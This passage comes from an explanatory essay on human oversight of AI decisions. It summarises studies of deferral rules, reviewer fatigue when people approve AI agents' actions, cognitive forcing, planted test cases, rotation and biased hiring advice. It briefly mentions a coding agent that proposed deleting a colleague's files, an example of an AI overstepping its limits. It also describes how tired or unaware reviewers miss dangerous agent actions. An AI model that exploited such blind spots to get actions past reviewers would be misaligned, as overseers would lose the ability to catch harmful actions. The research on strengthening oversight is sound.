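The right-hand side is the chance that the system's best guess is correct. An older approach, which goes back to the 1950s, uses only the system's confidence, so a system that is 60 percent sure might hand a case to someone who gets such cases right 55 percent of the time.

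In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that the simple rule sends every case to one reviewer if that person is better than the system and all the other reviewers. Their method, DeCCaF, assigns different costs to different mistakes and limits how many cases each reviewer can take. It then looks for the assignments with the lowest total expected cost. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine artificial analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average.

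All these methods need an estimate of how often people are wrong, so somebody has to check a sample of their answers. This is feasible for questions of fact, but when a conflict can't be resolved, there may be no value to use for $q_h$.

### A reviewer who gets tired

The rule also treats the person's error rate as fixed, although it may rise with every question the system asks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ cases. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 per case until it reaches 0.2. At case number $\ell$, reliability is

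$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable up to case 25. At case 50, reliability is $1 - 0.02 \times 25 = 0.5$, so the reviewer misses half of the dangerous actions. Reliability reaches its floor of 0.2 at case 65, and from then on the reviewer misses four out of five.

Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated the actions above a threshold. Dangerous actions could therefore get through in two ways: the system might not escalate them, or the tired reviewer might approve them. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest through:

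| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64 percent of the actions produces 80 questions, and the reviewer is at the floor for the last 16. Escalating everything produces 125 questions, with the reviewer at the floor for the last 61. Asking fewer questions makes the system miss some dangerous actions, but the reviewer catches enough others to make up for them.

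The result comes from a simulation on 125 actions, and Turan says its shape follows from the assumed fatigue. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. Turan's own error weights, which ignore fatigue, favour escalating almost everything, because they count a forbidden action that gets through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The model also sets a fresh reviewer's reliability high. In Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment, testers missed most of the commands even early in a session. If a reviewer starts at 17 percent reliability, fatigue can't lower it much, so asking fewer questions would help much less than the table indicates.

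Which actions were dangerous is also debatable. The labels are Turan's own, and three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe.

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work, citing DeCCaF for reviewers' limited capacity and FALCON for their fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe FALCON in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It counts how many cases a person has already handled and learns when to use their remaining attention. A moderately hard case may be worth escalating to a fresh reviewer but not to one who has already handled a hundred others. In tests with simulated people, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that sent people a similar share of the cases.

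FALCON assumes a fatigue curve, whereas Mou and colleagues' system tracks the reviewer's recent results and sends fewer cases after a run of mistakes, so it can adjust when a reviewer recovers after lunch. But it gets results only for cases it has sent to the reviewer, and only if someone soon finds out whether the answers were right. Mou and colleagues tested it on simulated experts too, though some followed accuracy curves from real people who had labelled images.

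None of these models accounts for delay, which caused the known damage during the San Francisco blackout. A fuller version would add to $a$ a penalty for waiting that increases as the queue grows.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The other remedies change the review itself. Mitchell and colleagues listed them in 2026, from questions at the moment of decision to breaks, training and changes in who does the reviewing. They propose using these remedies in combination, and the evidence for them varies widely.

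One proposal is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they continue. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions, and for a quarter of the meals it named the wrong ingredient.

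Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
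| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people did much better on those meals without any AI. Across all the meals, forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the others. That gap may be due to chance, or forcing designs may have made people somewhat more suspicious of good advice.

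The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports forcing in general but gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over a 30-second wait, which is easier to add to existing software.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less the more it kept them from following bad advice. An employer who chooses between designs by asking staff which they prefer may well pick the worse one. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped those who don't. The difference was clear for the complete answer, including the substitute, but both groups improved by a similar amount on the first choice.

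People who judge first are still influenced by the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. In a statistical model of 560 final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 30 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 50 percent would end up near 39 percent. The AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure. Moving towards a second opinion is often sensible, but these experts did so whether or not the AI's estimate would have improved their own.

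Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. The paper also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This suggests the office could put the court's list of pending cases next to the deletion request, so the manager can check the request against it at a glance.

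### Questions about a plan's assumptions

A newer experiment used forcing questions on plans like those that coding agents write, and this time review improved. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans each contained one deliberate error, such as a missing step.

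After a first look, participants rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, with a false option mixed in. Another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted errors.

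The questions about assumptions did the most to stop people accepting faulty work, without increasing mental load. People who got them also changed their ratings significantly more often than those who got no questions, though the effect was small (a Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). Doing both exercises worked no better than answering the assumption questions alone. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which again suggests that their opinions are a poor guide to what works.

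The questions take little effort to produce, since a language model wrote them. But they can only cover assumptions that this model notices. When the coding agent proposed deleting a colleague's experiment files, a good question would have been whether every file belonged to the user. A model that overlooked this problem when planning might overlook it again when writing the questions.

### Reasons for yes as well as no

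The Home Office's immigration tool and the Polish profiling system both required staff to give reasons for rejecting the system's output but not for accepting it. An obvious remedy is to require reasons for both. The most relevant experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested the problem but not this remedy.

In one study, 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had copied the right greenhouse-gas figure from a company report. Half could mark a figure as wrong without correcting it. The other half also had to enter the correct figure, so rejecting took more work than accepting. As expected, the second group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors.

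They also rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because looking up the right figure showed some people that the AI had been correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. So requiring extra work for a rejection doesn't always make decisions worse on average, but it changes which mistakes people make. Similar average accuracy isn't reassuring where a missed error can get someone deported and a mistaken rejection only means a second look at the file.

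Requiring a reason for every decision would take a lot of time. If a reviewer handles 1,000 requests, refuses 28 and needs a minute per reason, explaining only the refusals takes 28 minutes, while explaining everything takes almost 17 hours. Staff would probably start pasting in stock phrases. A quicker option is to require a reason for a random 5 percent of decisions, whether the reviewer approved or refused the request. That takes about 50 minutes, and reviewers can't save themselves work by choosing one answer over the other.

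### Planted test cases

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests, which they call "canaries", for people who oversee AI agents. Anyone who missed one would get a break, a different task or retraining. They cite airport studies from 2005 and 2025, but both are about how well planted images measure a screener's performance, which is a separate question from whether the images make screeners more alert.

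Measuring one person this way takes a long time. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day and 1 percent of them are planted. After 20 working days, the reviewer has seen 40 planted requests. If the reviewer caught 30 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 60 to 86 percent, which is too wide a range to justify retraining the reviewer. For a team of 25 such reviewers, the margin of error on the overall catch rate after the same month is less than 3 percentage points. Anthropic planted only one command per tester in its experiment, so it could measure the catch rate of the group but not of each tester.

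The planted cases also have to be as hard as the real ones. Mou and colleagues examined data from people who labelled images and found nine who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules, so a manager who planted only swapped digits would overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

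In the example above, planted cases add only 1 percent to the workload, and the software must ensure that approving one has no effect. Mitchell and colleagues worry more about surveillance, since an employer could use the scores to judge staff instead of supporting them. Once the scores affect people's jobs, reviewers also have a reason to learn what planted cases look like, and they may not catch any more of the real ones.

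### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if the two work independently, as in the Uber example. But even reviewers who never speak to each other tend to miss the same errors, because some are harder to see than others.

Beck and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose half of the errors are swapped digits and half require understanding the rules. One reviewer catches 56.5 percent on average, so a calculation that treats the two reviewers' mistakes as unrelated predicts that together they would catch 81 percent. Working out each kind separately gives a lower answer:

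$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.18^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.69^2) \approx 0.75$$

Two reviewers would catch about 97 percent of the swapped digits but only 52 percent of the harder errors. The true figures are probably lower, because errors also vary in difficulty within each kind.

A second review doubles the labour and, if either reviewer can refuse a request, nearly doubles the mistaken refusals. Both drawbacks are easier to justify for a small number of serious decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional review only for consequential actions. A second reviewer with different training might add more than one with the same blind spots, so the office could pair a lawyer with a records clerk.

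### Rotation and breaks

In Turan's model, rotating five reviewers would catch every dangerous action, because each would take 25 of the 125 actions and never exceed their capacity. This result assumes that fresh reviewers don't make mistakes, but attention does seem to decline within a few hours in real work.

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. The later readings produced about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. This is the opposite of the error in Turan's model, where a tired reviewer lets too much through. An employer who watches only for rising approval rates could miss this kind of decline.

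The study measured the decline but didn't test whether rotation prevents it. Rotating too often may also lower accuracy, because people can need a few cases to warm up. One of FALCON's example curves, for a session of 200 cases, starts at 80 percent accuracy, peaks at 95 percent after five cases, and falls to about 94 percent by case 50 and 72.5 percent by case 100. On that curve, swapping reviewers every 50 cases would avoid nearly all the fatigue, while swapping every five would keep everyone in the warm-up phase. Real curves will differ, so an employer would have to measure its own reviewers.

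Rotation also requires more trained staff, and a newcomer may not know the background to a long-running task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people also rotate between working with the AI and doing the same task without it, which should help them keep the skills needed to judge its output.

### Motivation and the reviewer's role

Even an alert reviewer needs a reason to disagree with the machine. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10 percent, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, and most participants could not win it. By contrast, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that financial stakes made people more likely to override AI advice, which improved their accuracy.

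The same paper found that AI advice makes people much less willing to admit ignorance. In one of its experiments, people with nothing at stake declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 percent of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice declined 7 percent of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer should be able to escalate the question, but an "I don't know" button may not be enough if the screen has already shown the machine's answer.

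Attitudes toward AI made a clearer difference than bonuses in Beck and colleagues' data. People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. An employer could put some sceptics on each review team, but people could easily fake their answers to an attitude test if the job depended on it.

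Review also has to be bearable for the people doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear description of their role and a chance to talk to other reviewers. These were workshops, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

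### Fair and unfair advice

Reviewers also bring their own preferences to a decision. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return money to a lender. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other things, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

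Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A third worked alone, a third had recommendations from a fair model, and a third had recommendations from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair advice no more often than the unfair advice, and followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

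The unfair advice still had an effect. Professionals tended to favour women when they worked alone, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to choose fewer Italians. The professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but is weaker evidence that professionals don't care whether advice is fair. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were about 91 percent accurate, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair ones. Wanting higher pay was therefore a reason to follow the generic AI, while wanting to be fair was a reason to follow the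 other, and these motives could have cancelled out. Participants also followed the AI's advice so little overall that a difference would have been hard to detect.

Other reviewers have followed biased advice much more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 kinds of jobs. The participants mirrored the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate.

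In interviews after the European experiment, the professionals described something close to a rule conflict. They were supposed to choose the best candidate for the company and also treat applicants fairly. When the two clashed, they put the company's interests first, and they didn't want to challenge their employer's guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

EU Policy Lab recommends such guidance, along with giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This guidance would be a precedence rule for people. Nobody in the experiment received one, so it is unknown whether it would have changed their choices. The researchers could find out by repeating the experiment and giving a random half of the professionals a written company rule that fairness comes first.
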